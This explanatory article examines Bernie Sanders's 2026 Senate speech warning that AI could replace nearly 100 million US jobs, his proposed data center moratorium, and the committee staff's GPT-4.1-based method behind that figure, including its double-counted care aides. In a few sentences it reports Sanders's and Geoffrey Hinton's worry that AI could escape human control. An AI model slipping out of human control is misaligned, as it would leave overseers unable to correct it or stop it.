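# Bernie Sanders's 2026 warning on AI job losses and his proposed ban on new data centers

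## What Sanders said in the Senate on 25 February 2026

On 25 February 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, told the US Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He said he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centers. His speech is on pages S673 and S674 of the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of proceedings in Congress.

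A data center is a building or campus of computer servers. Many data centers run websites, email and company records. Companies use AI data centers to train AI models or run them for customers. The computing capacity this takes is called compute. A data center's size is usually given in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power. One megawatt covers the average demand of roughly 800 American homes. A moratorium is a legal halt that lasts until a stated date or until a stated condition is met.

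### Sanders's position and the report he cited

Sanders was the ranking member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, meaning the senior member of its minority party. A photograph with Daly (2026), *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*, shows him questioning the nominee for surgeon general at a committee hearing the same day. A ranking member has a staff and can publish what they write, but does not run the committee, which had a Republican majority in 2026.

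In the speech, Sanders credited the jobs figure to a "well-researched report" he had released as ranking member. That report, the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), is labeled "Minority Staff Report" and dated 6 October 2025. Sanders directed his own staff to write it, so the figure comes from him and his staff rather than the whole committee.

The staff produced their estimate by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each occupation machines could take over. Sanders did not mention this in the speech. The staff also wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and presented the estimate as one possible future, in which corporations push hard to replace workers. Sanders kept the word "could" but left out most of their other caveats.

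### How the proposal arose

The jobs figure predates the call for a moratorium and arose separately from it. In the summary of the October report, the staff listed nine remedies, including a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, a tax on large corporations that automate, and a rule making large corporations give workers at least 20% of their stock. None concerned data centers. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, also pointed readers to an op-ed he had published with Fox News that morning.

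The idea of a federal halt came from environmental campaigners. In December 2025, more than 200 advocacy groups, led by Food and Water Watch, wrote to the leaders of both chambers to ask for one. They were worried about electricity bills and the climate, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders took up the demand on 16 December in a social media post with a short video. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*.

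Sanders's reasons differed from those of the environmental groups that had designed the measure. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* lists the video's three points: who is pushing AI, what it will do to the working class, and how many children now get emotional support from it instead of from people. Power and water were not among them. Sanders used an environmental measure to address a much larger set of harms, most of which happen far from any building site.

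In February 2026 he repeated the call at Stanford University, where he appeared with Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California. Then on 23 February the mayor of Denver announced a data center moratorium for the city, and Sanders responded the same day in a statement from his office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. He recalled that a few months earlier people had seen his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". (The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s.) This time he began with land, water and electricity costs before moving on to jobs and the fear that AI could escape human control. He wrote that AI would "likely" have a catastrophic effect on working-class Americans and eliminate "tens of millions" of jobs. Two days later, in the Senate, he gave a higher figure but made a less certain claim, saying that AI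 "could" replace nearly 100 million jobs.

### How large a change, and how large an investment

Sanders opened the speech by describing the size and speed of the change. He cited Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems, for the finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. He also made two comparisons with the past, and both need some correction.

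Sanders's first comparison was with the Industrial Revolution. He cited the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution will be 10 times bigger and 10 times faster, which Sanders restated as "100 times the impact." Hassabis had used the first two figures in a newspaper interview in the summer of 2025. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes him as saying the change would be "maybe" 10 times faster, a hedge that Sanders omitted.

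Hassabis had also multiplied the two figures. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he describes ten times the impact arriving in ten years instead of a hundred, and calls this "100X, the impact and the speed combined." On those assumptions, the total change is 10 times that of the Industrial Revolution, and the average yearly change is 100 times as large. Sanders presented the yearly figure as the total. His worry that workers and legislatures will have no time to adjust rests on the yearly rate, so he could have made the same point with the correct figure. All of these figures, including the 100, are based on one executive's guesses about the future.

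Sanders also compared the spending on AI with the Moon program. He said that four AI companies were spending some $670 billion on data centers in 2026, and that as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) this was 10 times what the country spent each year on the Moon program. The same figure appears in a *Wall Street Journal* analysis by Meghan Bobrowsky and colleagues, which Low (2026) reposted in *AI Cost 2nd Largest In US History* two weeks before the speech. The journalists wrote "up to" $670 billion, which is the sum of projected 2026 capital spending at Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet ($185 billion), Microsoft ($150 billion) and Meta ($135 billion). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta supplied their own projections, and the journalists used the high end of the range for Alphabet and Meta. The Microsoft number came from Visible Alpha, a provider of analysts' estimates.

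US GDP was running at $31.49 trillion a year at the end of 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026). The $670 billion is therefore about 2.1% of GDP. How that compares with Apollo depends on which Apollo year one picks:

- **The peak year.** Apollo took 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, as Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated for the Congressional Research Service. Against that year, which was 1966, the four companies' spending is a little over 5 times as large.
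- **An average year.** The program cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, by the count in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The same share of the 2020 economy would be $655.1 billion, according to the society's data in Dreier, in *Project Apollo 1960*. That is about 3.1% of one year's GDP, or 0.2% a year when spread over 14 years. Against an average year, the companies' spending is roughly 10 times as large.

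Sanders said "each year", so his ratio holds if he meant the average. The $670 billion figure is shakier because it covers everything the four companies count as capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, and some of the money goes to sites outside the United States. Other totals from the same weeks were a little lower. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gave about $650 billion, up from $359 billion in 2025, and Fortune (2026) gave more than $630 billion. These differences don't change the order of magnitude, and the sums have grown since. By June, a commentary in The Washington Times (2026) put the year's investment at $800 billion for five companies, with Oracle added.

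Sanders exaggerated when he called this "the most significant investment in human history." In the *Journal*'s own comparison, the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 was larger as a share of the American economy.

### From billionaires' profits to a moratorium

After the opening, Sanders asked who is pushing AI, who will gain from it and who will get hurt. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, and argued that they invest in AI because it will increase their wealth and power. He contrasted them with the 60% of Americans who, he said, live paycheck to paycheck, and he relied on this contrast for the rest of the speech. Sanders said that AI "can do a lot of good things", but he objected to who owns it and who makes the decisions.

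Sanders next turned to jobs. He quoted several industry leaders saying that machines will soon do most or all human work, and acknowledged that they might be exaggerating. He then cited the staff estimate that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost over a decade, including those of 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants and 89% of fast food workers.

Sanders was talking about displacement, the loss of existing jobs because machines do the work. Displacement differs from exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment in a highly exposed occupation can fall, hold steady or grow. The staff estimate is a gross figure, so it counts only the jobs removed, while a net figure would subtract the new jobs created over the same period. A gross loss of 100 million jobs would be a catastrophe if nothing replaced them, but much milder if the economy created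 90 million others in the meantime.

Sanders responded to that by asking how people will find new jobs "if there are no new jobs to find?" A truck driver who loses work can retrain as a programmer only if programming still needs people. If AI can take the new jobs as well as the old ones, the net loss moves toward the gross loss, and the reassuring history of earlier machines is a poor guide. Sanders's argument depends heavily on this step, but he asserted it more than he argued for it. The only employment data in the speech came from a Stanford study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in exposed jobs. That is evidence about one group so far, and it doesn't show whether new work will appear for the rest.

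Sanders then said that people want to be useful, whether they are doctors, janitors or snowplow operators, and that many of them get to know other people through their jobs. This objection to AI job losses would stand even if the government replaced every lost wage. It is slightly at odds with his staff's October proposal for a shorter working week, though shortening everyone's week differs from eliminating some people's jobs.

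Sanders cited a poll by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. In the poll, 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship, and more than half used it that way regularly. He asked whether anyone thought the past 20 years of social media had been good for young people, and whether the companies behind it should now have more influence over them.

One of the longest passages was about humans losing control of AI. Sanders said that Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist often called the godfather of AI, had told him there was a real chance of this happening. Sanders also said that the people who build these systems admit they do not fully understand how the systems reach decisions, and that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion calculations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros).

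Sanders discussed electricity and water last and most briefly. His example was a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, which he said would be the size of Manhattan and use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. That is very roughly 1,400 megawatts.

Before presenting his proposal, Sanders responded to a common argument for rapid data center construction, that the United States must stay ahead of China. He said nobody should want to win a race to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet.

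Sanders then announced that he would introduce legislation "to ban the development of new AI data centers", saying the country needed to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up." From the next sentence on, he called the proposal a "moratorium" instead of a "ban", four times in all. In ordinary usage, a moratorium is temporary and a ban is not, but he gave no end date in the speech and no condition for lifting the halt. A month later, the draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) added a condition, under which construction would stop until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

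Each time Sanders said "moratorium", he described it as a way to gain time to work out how AI can benefit workers, how to make it safe, and how to keep it from harming the environment or raising the price of electricity. He did not claim that a halt would itself save jobs. He connected AI to data centers step by step only in the passage on electricity and water, where he explained that AI needs calculations, which require buildings full of servers. He did not lay out the steps connecting data centers to jobs. For a moratorium to protect jobs, fewer new data centers would have to mean less compute, less compute would have to slow progress in AI, and the slower progress would have to lead to Congress passing laws before the jobs are lost.

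## How committee staff arrived at nearly 100 million jobs

The Senate HELP Committee staff reached their estimate by adding up several hundred smaller ones, one for each occupation. They explained the method in two short paragraphs of a 25-page report.

### The calculation, step by step

The task lists came from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The staff worked in six steps:

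1. They took O*NET's list of 867 occupations and found detailed tasks for 774 of them. They left out some military and creative jobs.
2. The 774 occupations had 15,638 tasks between them, about 20 each. Of these, 11,905 were core tasks and 3,733 were supplemental tasks, which matter less to the occupation.
3. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to give every task one of four ratings. Machines could not automate it, could automate it with a "human-in-the-loop" (a person who supervises or steps in), could partially automate it, or could fully automate it. The question covered the next ten years and AI technology of all kinds, including automated machines.
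4. They combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, counting core tasks double.
5. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
6. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people who worked in the occupation in 2023, then added up the results. The total was 97 million.

The rating step builds on *GPTs are GPTs*, an earlier study of which tasks language models could affect.

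The method can be written as a formula. Let r be the value of a task's rating, from 0 (machines cannot do it) to 1 (machines can do all of it). Let w be the task's weight, which is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one. Then, for each occupation:

score = (sum of w × r) ÷ (sum of w)

jobs lost = f(score) × employment in 2023

Here f is the rule that turns a score into a share of workers displaced. The staff did not print that rule, the prompt they gave GPT-4.1, or the values of the two middle ratings, so nobody outside the committee can repeat the calculation exactly.

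An invented occupation shows how much the missing values matter. Suppose there are 100,000 ticket clerks, with four core tasks and two supplemental ones, so that the weights add up to 10. GPT-4.1 rates one core task as fully automatable. It rates two core tasks and one supplemental task as partially automatable, and the remaining two tasks as not automatable. The score is then (2 + 5p) ÷ 10, where p is the value of "partially automated". If the score is also the share of clerks displaced, the results are:

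| Value of "partially automated" | Score | Ticket clerks displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.37 | 36,667 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 45,000 |
| 2/3 | 0.53 | 53,333 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 70,000 |

Every row uses the same answers from GPT-4.1. Changing only the value that a staff member assigned to one of the ratings more than triples the estimated job loss.

The choice of f can matter even more. If employers keep their clerks until machines can do nearly everything, and so f counts jobs as lost only when the score passes 0.9, no ticket clerk loses a job in any row.

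### Working back from the published table

The staff published results for only the 20 occupations with the largest losses. Those losses add up to about 32.3 million jobs, a third of the total. The rest come from roughly 750 other occupations.

The staff's table gives the number and percentage of jobs lost for each of the 20 occupations. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the workforce the staff started from, such as about 3.7 million fast food and counter workers and 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers. The staff credited these counts to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) without naming the data series. They match the BLS table *Occupations with the most job growth*, which lists 3,734,100 fast food and counter workers and 2,211,300 heavy-truck drivers in 2023. That table is part of the bureau's ten-year employment projections, which count self-employed people as well as employees.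 Counted this way, the country had 167.8 million jobs in 2023, and the staff estimate amounts to 58% of them.

The match is close enough to suggest the missing rating values. Multiplying the 2,211,300 truck drivers by 7/15 gives 1,031,940, exactly the staff's figure. Similar fractions reproduce the staff's figures to the nearest job for registered nurses (25/63), fast food workers (125/141) and software developers (31/57). All four denominators are multiples of three, as expected from averaging ratings worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. So the staff probably spaced the four ratings evenly and used each score directly as the share of workers displaced, though this is an inference from their table and they don't state it.

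If that is right, "replaced" covers a lot of work that machines could not do alone. A task that machines could do only in part, or only with a person supervising, still counted as replacing a third or two-thirds as many workers as a fully automatable task. An occupation could score as high as two-thirds without any task that GPT-4.1 rated fully automatable.

Truck drivers' score of 0.47, for example, would result if 60% of their weighted tasks earned 1/3 and the other 40% earned 2/3. GPT-4.1 may therefore have judged that machines could not fully take over any part of a trucker's work, even though the staff's estimate counts a million trucking jobs as lost. The same could be true of 14 of the 20 listed occupations, which account for 19.1 million of the 32.3 million jobs. For fast food workers, however, a score of 89% means that GPT-4.1 must have rated at least about two-thirds of their weighted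 tasks as fully automatable. The staff could settle the question for every occupation by publishing the ratings.

### Care aides counted twice

Two rows of the table can't both be right. The staff estimated that 40% of home health aides (1,574,601) and 25% of personal care aides (973,098) would lose their jobs. Those figures imply about 3.9 million workers in each occupation, or 7.8 million in total, which is more than the 7.5 million people BLS counts in all healthcare support occupations.

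BLS reports the two occupations as one group, "home health and personal care aides", with 3,961,900 jobs in 2023. The staff's two figures are 39.7% and 24.6% of that number, which round to the printed percentages. The staff used the whole group's workforce for each occupation and so counted the same people twice.

O*NET describes home health aides and personal care aides separately, but the employment count for each covers both. The home health aides page in O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* lists national employment of 3,961,900, with a note that the data include personal care aides. The staff matched O*NET occupations to BLS counts by occupation code, and an analyst who does that can easily make the mistake of counting the combined figure once for each occupation.

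The two rows add up to 2.5 million lost jobs, or 64% of the aides, although neither occupation scores above 40%. Counting every aide once gives a loss of 973,098 to 1,574,601 jobs, depending on how the workforce divides between the two occupations. The overcount is therefore 1.0 to 1.6 million jobs, less than 2% of the staff estimate.

There may be similar errors elsewhere. For team assemblers, the staff used the count for a wider BLS group of miscellaneous assemblers and fabricators. For teaching assistants in schools, they used a total that includes special education assistants, whom the row's title excludes. They may have counted those extra workers again in the unpublished rows. But most of the combined BLS groups are much smaller than the care aides group. Buyers and purchasing agents, for instance, have 524,100 jobs. Fixing every error of this kind would probably lower the total by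 a few percent at most, so the double count mainly raises doubts about how carefully the staff checked their work.

### From automatable tasks to lost jobs

A larger problem is the step from tasks to jobs, because the staff measured exposure and reported it as displacement. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of faster economic growth, made this his main complaint the day after the report came out. He wrote in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (2025) that the analysis "confuses automation with annihilation."

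Treating a score of 47% as a loss of 47% of jobs assumes that every core task takes the same amount of working time, that employers can combine the leftover tasks into fewer full-time jobs, and that customers will want the same amount of the product or service even if automation makes it cheaper.

These assumptions suit some workplaces well. If software handles half of the calls at a large call center, the company can answer the rest with half as many people. The assumptions don't suit trucking, because a driver whose paperwork, route planning and inspections are all automated still has to sit in the truck, and the company needs as many drivers as it has trucks on the road. Fast Company's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025) similarly noted that one task that is hard to automate can be enough to save a job. It also noted that the estimate leaves out new jobs that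 combine human and machine work.

Besides questioning GPT-4.1, the staff read company filings and transcripts of investor calls, which included a case where demand makes a big difference. JPMorgan Chase had told investors that it expected its operations team to shrink by about 10% over roughly five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Each unit of business would then need about 28% less labor, but employment would fall by only 10% because there would be more business to handle. The staff's formula doesn't account for this growth, so it would treat a 28% saving in labor as a 28% loss of jobs.

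(None of the company evidence entered the 97 million. The staff used it to argue that corporations want to replace workers, and set it in a table beside each company's layoffs, profits and executive pay. The table doesn't establish that AI caused the layoffs. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts, for example, took place over five years, a period that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT.)

The formula also omits wages and the price of equipment, although a machine that can do a task replaces a worker only if it is cheaper than the worker. This omission matters most for fast food and counter workers, who top the staff's table with 3.3 million predicted job losses. They are among the lowest-paid workers in the country, with a median wage of $30,480 in 2024, according to BLS. The median for software developers was $133,080, so a restaurant owner saves much less by automating a counter job than a software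 company saves by automating a developer's. Yet the staff estimate that 89% of the fast food jobs would disappear, compared with 54% of the developers' jobs.

The estimate also doesn't account for how long adoption takes. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2024) says that technology's effects on occupations "tend to be gradual, not sudden", since employers and workers need time to fit new tools into how they do business. New technology may also change the mix of tasks in an occupation without reducing demand for it.

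The staff took their 2023 job counts from the same set of projections, which also has an estimate for 2033. The two sets of figures could hardly be further apart:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Staff estimate: share replaced in ten years | BLS projection: change in jobs by 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,734,100 | 89% | +5.7% |
| Cashiers | 3,338,800 | 59% | −10.6% |
| Registered nurses | 3,300,100 | 40% | +6.0% |
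| Heavy-truck drivers | 2,211,300 | 47% | +4.6% |
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 54% | +17.9% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,663,800 | 76% | −5.0% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,562,000 | 64% | +5.8% |

BLS projected a gain of 6.7 million jobs across the whole economy. This doesn't refute the staff's estimate, because the BLS figures are net changes and the staff's are gross losses. BLS also assumed that technology would advance at its historical pace and that the economy would be at full employment in 2033. Its economists wrote that if technology advanced much more rapidly than in the past, their methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results." Sanders expects such an advance. The projections are a fair picture of what happens if AI resembles earlier technologies, but they don't show whether it will.

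### Gross losses and ordinary turnover

The staff estimate is gross, so its size is hard to judge without knowing how many jobs disappear in a normal decade. For comparison, about 6% of US workers lose their jobs every year because employers downsize or close, according to *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants automation to speed up productivity growth, is one of the staff report's harshest critics.

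ITIF used that figure to play down a forecast the staff had quoted, of 300 million jobs lost worldwide, which it calculated as about 1% of jobs a year over ten years. But the staff's own estimate of 97 million lost jobs, spread evenly over a decade, comes to 9.7 million a year, or 5.8% of the 2023 total. If these were added to the usual losses, the rate at which Americans lose their jobs would roughly double. The economy normally absorbs its 6% because other employers are hiring at the same time, so the outcome would again depend on whether new jobs appear.

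The staff did give a reason to doubt that new jobs would offset the losses. They cited research from MIT and Boston University, which found that automation removed work faster than new work appeared between 1987 and 2016, reversing the earlier pattern. This supports Sanders's pessimism better than anything he said about new jobs in the speech, but it falls well short of showing that the net loss would approach 97 million. Even after decades of that trend, total employment grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Automation can eliminate work in some industries while a growing population and rising demand add jobs in others.

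### A language model as the judge

Most of the public criticism was about the staff's use of ChatGPT, which they disclosed in the report's summary and table titles. On the day of release, Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described the work as a "ChatGPT-based analysis". ITIF responded, "You can't make this up." Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was more polite, commending the staff for their "pioneering use of ChatGPT to model job losses" before turning to what he considered serious problems with the report and its proposed tax on robots.

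Some of the criticism came from the left. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble, not the apocalypse* pointed out that ChatGPT was the key source for the 97 million figure, and argued that politicians known for opposing Silicon Valley were repeating the industry's story about a coming AI revolution. On this view, the danger is a financial bubble, and Sanders was helping to inflate it. The objection has some force, since the staff asked one AI company's product how powerful AI would become and then used the answer against AI companies. But this doesn't show that the answer was too high, because a forecast can suit the industry's marketing and still be correct.

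A language model can rate 15,638 task descriptions quickly, using the same instructions for each. Human experts would take a long time and would probably apply the scale in different ways. But the staff needed to show that the model's ratings were good. They did not report having experts rate a sample of the tasks for comparison, asking the model the same questions twice, or trying a different model or a differently worded prompt. Any of these checks would have given readers some idea of the margin of error. The table instead gives job losses to the last digit, listing 3,310,372 lost fast food jobs rather than 3.3 million.

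GPT-4.1 also had the hard task of predicting what machines will be able to do in ten years. For much of the table, that means predicting progress in robotics. Nine of the 20 listed occupations consist mainly of physical work: fast food workers, freight and stock movers, shelf stockers, home health aides, janitors, waiters, truck drivers, personal care aides and team assemblers. They account for 15.1 million of the 32.3 million listed losses, or nearly half. Chatbots can't mop floors or lift patients, so these losses depend on robots becoming capable, safe and cheap enough to do such work. Human experts have no proven method for forecasting that either, but a single rating from a language model doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

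### What the staff conceded

The staff anticipated some of these objections in the report. They presented the total as one possible future, in which companies automate aggressively, and wrote that there was "tremendous uncertainty" about what AI and automation can really do, how they would affect the rest of the economy, and how governments and markets would respond. They also said that their "basic analysis reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT".

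Calling the estimate a scenario answers the objection that real companies might automate more slowly, if the scenario is that they automate everything they can. But the staff never made corporate behavior part of the calculation. They didn't produce a slower scenario for comparison or estimate how likely either one is. Calling it a scenario also doesn't justify converting partly automatable tasks into lost jobs, which would be doubtful however aggressively companies automated.

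The wording also changed when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the report. The office wrote of "up to 97 million jobs", which makes the figure sound like a maximum, but a higher value for "partially automated" would have produced a larger total.

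## Forecasts of job loss and tests of AI on paid work

Before citing the staff estimate, Sanders quoted "the owners and the leaders of this revolution" on what AI will do to work. He got most of their words right, but several of the original claims were narrower or more conditional than they sounded in the Senate.

### What the executives said

On 21 October 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that "AI and robots will replace all jobs." He was replying to an entrepreneur who had shared a news story about Amazon's robots, according to TASS's *Musk says AI, robots will replace humans, making work optional*. He gave no date, and he meant it as good news. In NE Herald's *Elon Musk says AI will take all jobs*, he compares future work to growing your own vegetables when you could buy them. He later told an investment forum that work would become optional in 10 to 20 years, as Fortune (2026) reported, whereas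 the staff estimate covers only the next 10.

Sanders quoted Bill Gates as saying that humans "won't be needed for most things". Gates made the prediction to the comedian Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025, but the CNBC report carried by NBC DFW's *Bill Gates* puts only "for most things" in quotation marks. Gates expected great medical advice and tutoring to become free and commonplace within a decade. He gave no date for making things, moving things and growing food, saying only "over time", but the HELP staff applied the ten-year deadline to those as well.

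Sanders changed the meaning most when he quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. He told the Senate that Suleyman had said AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman had told the *Financial Times* that this would happen to "most of those tasks", meaning the computer work of people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers (the full passage is in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). Sanders thus extended a claim about tasks to whole areas of work, much as his staff had extended one to jobs.

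Suleyman later stressed the "very important distinction" between tasks and jobs in a podcast interview, according to Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*. The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* presents this as a retreat, which seems partly justified because Suleyman's 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, called AI tools "fundamentally labor replacing". His deadline for the tasks falls between February and August 2027, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

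Sanders twice quoted a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if its exponential progress continued. He called continued progress "not certain", although he thought a decade of past progress supported it. Sanders left out this condition, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the whole sentence.

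The staff report includes Amodei's best-known forecast, made to Axios in May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). His tone has changed more than once since then. In May 2026 he suggested that automating 90% of a job might make people far more productive at the rest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). A month later he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

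The staff report, but not the speech, mentions Jim Farley, the head of Ford. It says he expected AI to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs "within the next decade". In the remark quoted by Fortune (2025), Farley says that AI will replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" but gives no time frame. He was speaking at a festival, where he argued that schools should prepare more young people for skilled trades. He also predicted a smaller effect on factory work there, saying that robots could do perhaps 10% of Ford's operations, or 20% with humanoid robots, "but it's not going to be 80%" (*Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind*, Mathews, 2025).

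### Amazon's 600,000 jobs

Sanders also said that Jeff Bezos "plans to replace at least 600,000 workers at Amazon with robots." The number comes from internal documents described in Karen Weise's *New York Times* story, reprinted as *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (Weise, 2025). Amazon executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to avoid adding to the US workforce even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Without the robots, Amazon would need more than 600,000 extra people to handle those sales. The figure therefore counts future hires avoided, and Amazon could reach it without dismissing any of its almost 1.2 million US workers.

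Like Sanders, the newspaper used the word "replace", in its headline. His claim about Bezos has less support. Two former senior leaders told Weise that Bezos had pushed employees for years to imagine fully automated operations, but Andy Jassy has been Amazon's chief executive since July 2021.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the views of one group inside the company. It also said it would hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season, but would not say how many of those jobs were permanent. Udit Madan, who runs its operations worldwide, said Amazon had often used savings from automation to create other jobs.

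Avoided hiring still affects people who would otherwise have found warehouse jobs in 2030. Some sites may also shrink. Amazon's analysts projected that a 4,000-person warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, would need as many as 1,200 fewer workers after a robotic refit. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Weise that if the plans worked, Amazon would become "a net job destroyer, not a net job creator."

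### How much weight the statements deserve

People who run AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results, so they are worth listening to on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. But this access gives them no special insight into how many nurses hospitals will hire, or how much more legal advice people will buy if the price falls.

They also have products to sell, and investors will pay more for a machine that can replace any worker than for one that speeds up paperwork. Musk has an especially direct interest. Senate HELP Committee staff pointed out that his Tesla pay plan could make him the world's first trillionaire if he gets a million robots and a million robotaxis into commercial use. But salesmanship doesn't explain everything, because warning of 20% unemployment also invites regulation. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei may have softened his message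 because it had become politically damaging, or because he had changed his mind.

An executive's plans for his own company are better evidence than his predictions about the economy, because he can carry out the plans. Jassy told Amazon employees in 2025 that AI would probably reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Amazon announced cuts of roughly 14,000 corporate jobs that October, about 4% of its white-collar workforce. The cuts show that Jassy was willing to reduce staff, but they don't prove that AI was doing the work of the people who left.

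### Exposure studies and the 47% estimate of 2013

The HELP staff based their task ratings on *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. They separated tasks that a model could speed up through a simple chat window from those that would also need new software built around the model. Human raters and GPT-4 both rated the tasks.

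With a simple interface, fewer than 2% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. The additional software raised the share to 46%, the figure the HELP staff quoted. That figure is not a forecast of job loss, because Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them, and did not predict how fast companies would adopt either.

An older study's estimate is also easily mistaken for a forecast. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University judged, with help from machine learning researchers, whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They used those judgments to train a statistical model, which estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations from features such as the need for dexterity, originality and social skill. About 47% of American workers were in occupations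 with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automatable within "perhaps" a decade or two, but said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a similar estimate for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using survey data on what individual workers do. They estimated that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. People with the same job title do different mixes of tasks, and many do at least some work that is hard to automate.

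Total US employment grew by about 14% in the ten years after 2013. Frey and Osborne were writing about technical potential, so this growth alone doesn't refute them, but anyone who had read their 47% as a forecast of imminent job losses would have been badly misled. Their model gave accountants a 94% probability of automation and developers of application software only 4%, yet programming was one of the first jobs that language models changed. GPT-4.1's ratings, which measure something different, put 64% of accountants' jobs and 54% of software developers' jobs at risk.

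### What economists forecast

Goldman Sachs has published one of the higher estimates by economists. In August 2025 its economists thought AI could displace 6–7% of US workers if companies adopted it widely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that by October 2026 Joseph Briggs of Goldman had raised this to as much as 9%, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. In June Briggs had put 9% at about 15 million workers over a decade and said they would be "reallocated to new positions," but in October he described them as displaced.

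The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, projects that 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupations by 2035 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The estimate excludes people who lose a job and find another in the same occupation.

The HELP staff also cited the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* for its finding that 40% of employers plan to cut staff because of AI. The HELP staff did not mention the Forum's projection that the world would gain more jobs than it lost by 2030. That projection covers many causes besides AI, such as aging populations and the move to cleaner energy.

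Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less worried than Amodei, the company's chief executive. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor market analyst Guy Berger writes that he is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expects a lot of painful gross disruption over years and probably decades.

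| Forecast | What it counts | Horizon | Gross or net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee staff, October 2025 | US jobs that AI and automation could replace | 10 years | Gross | 97 million, or 58% of jobs in 2023 |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | US workers displaced if adoption is wide | The AI transition | Gross | 6–7%, within a range of 3–14% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Workers displaced | About 10 years | Gross | Up to 9%, or about 15 million in the US |
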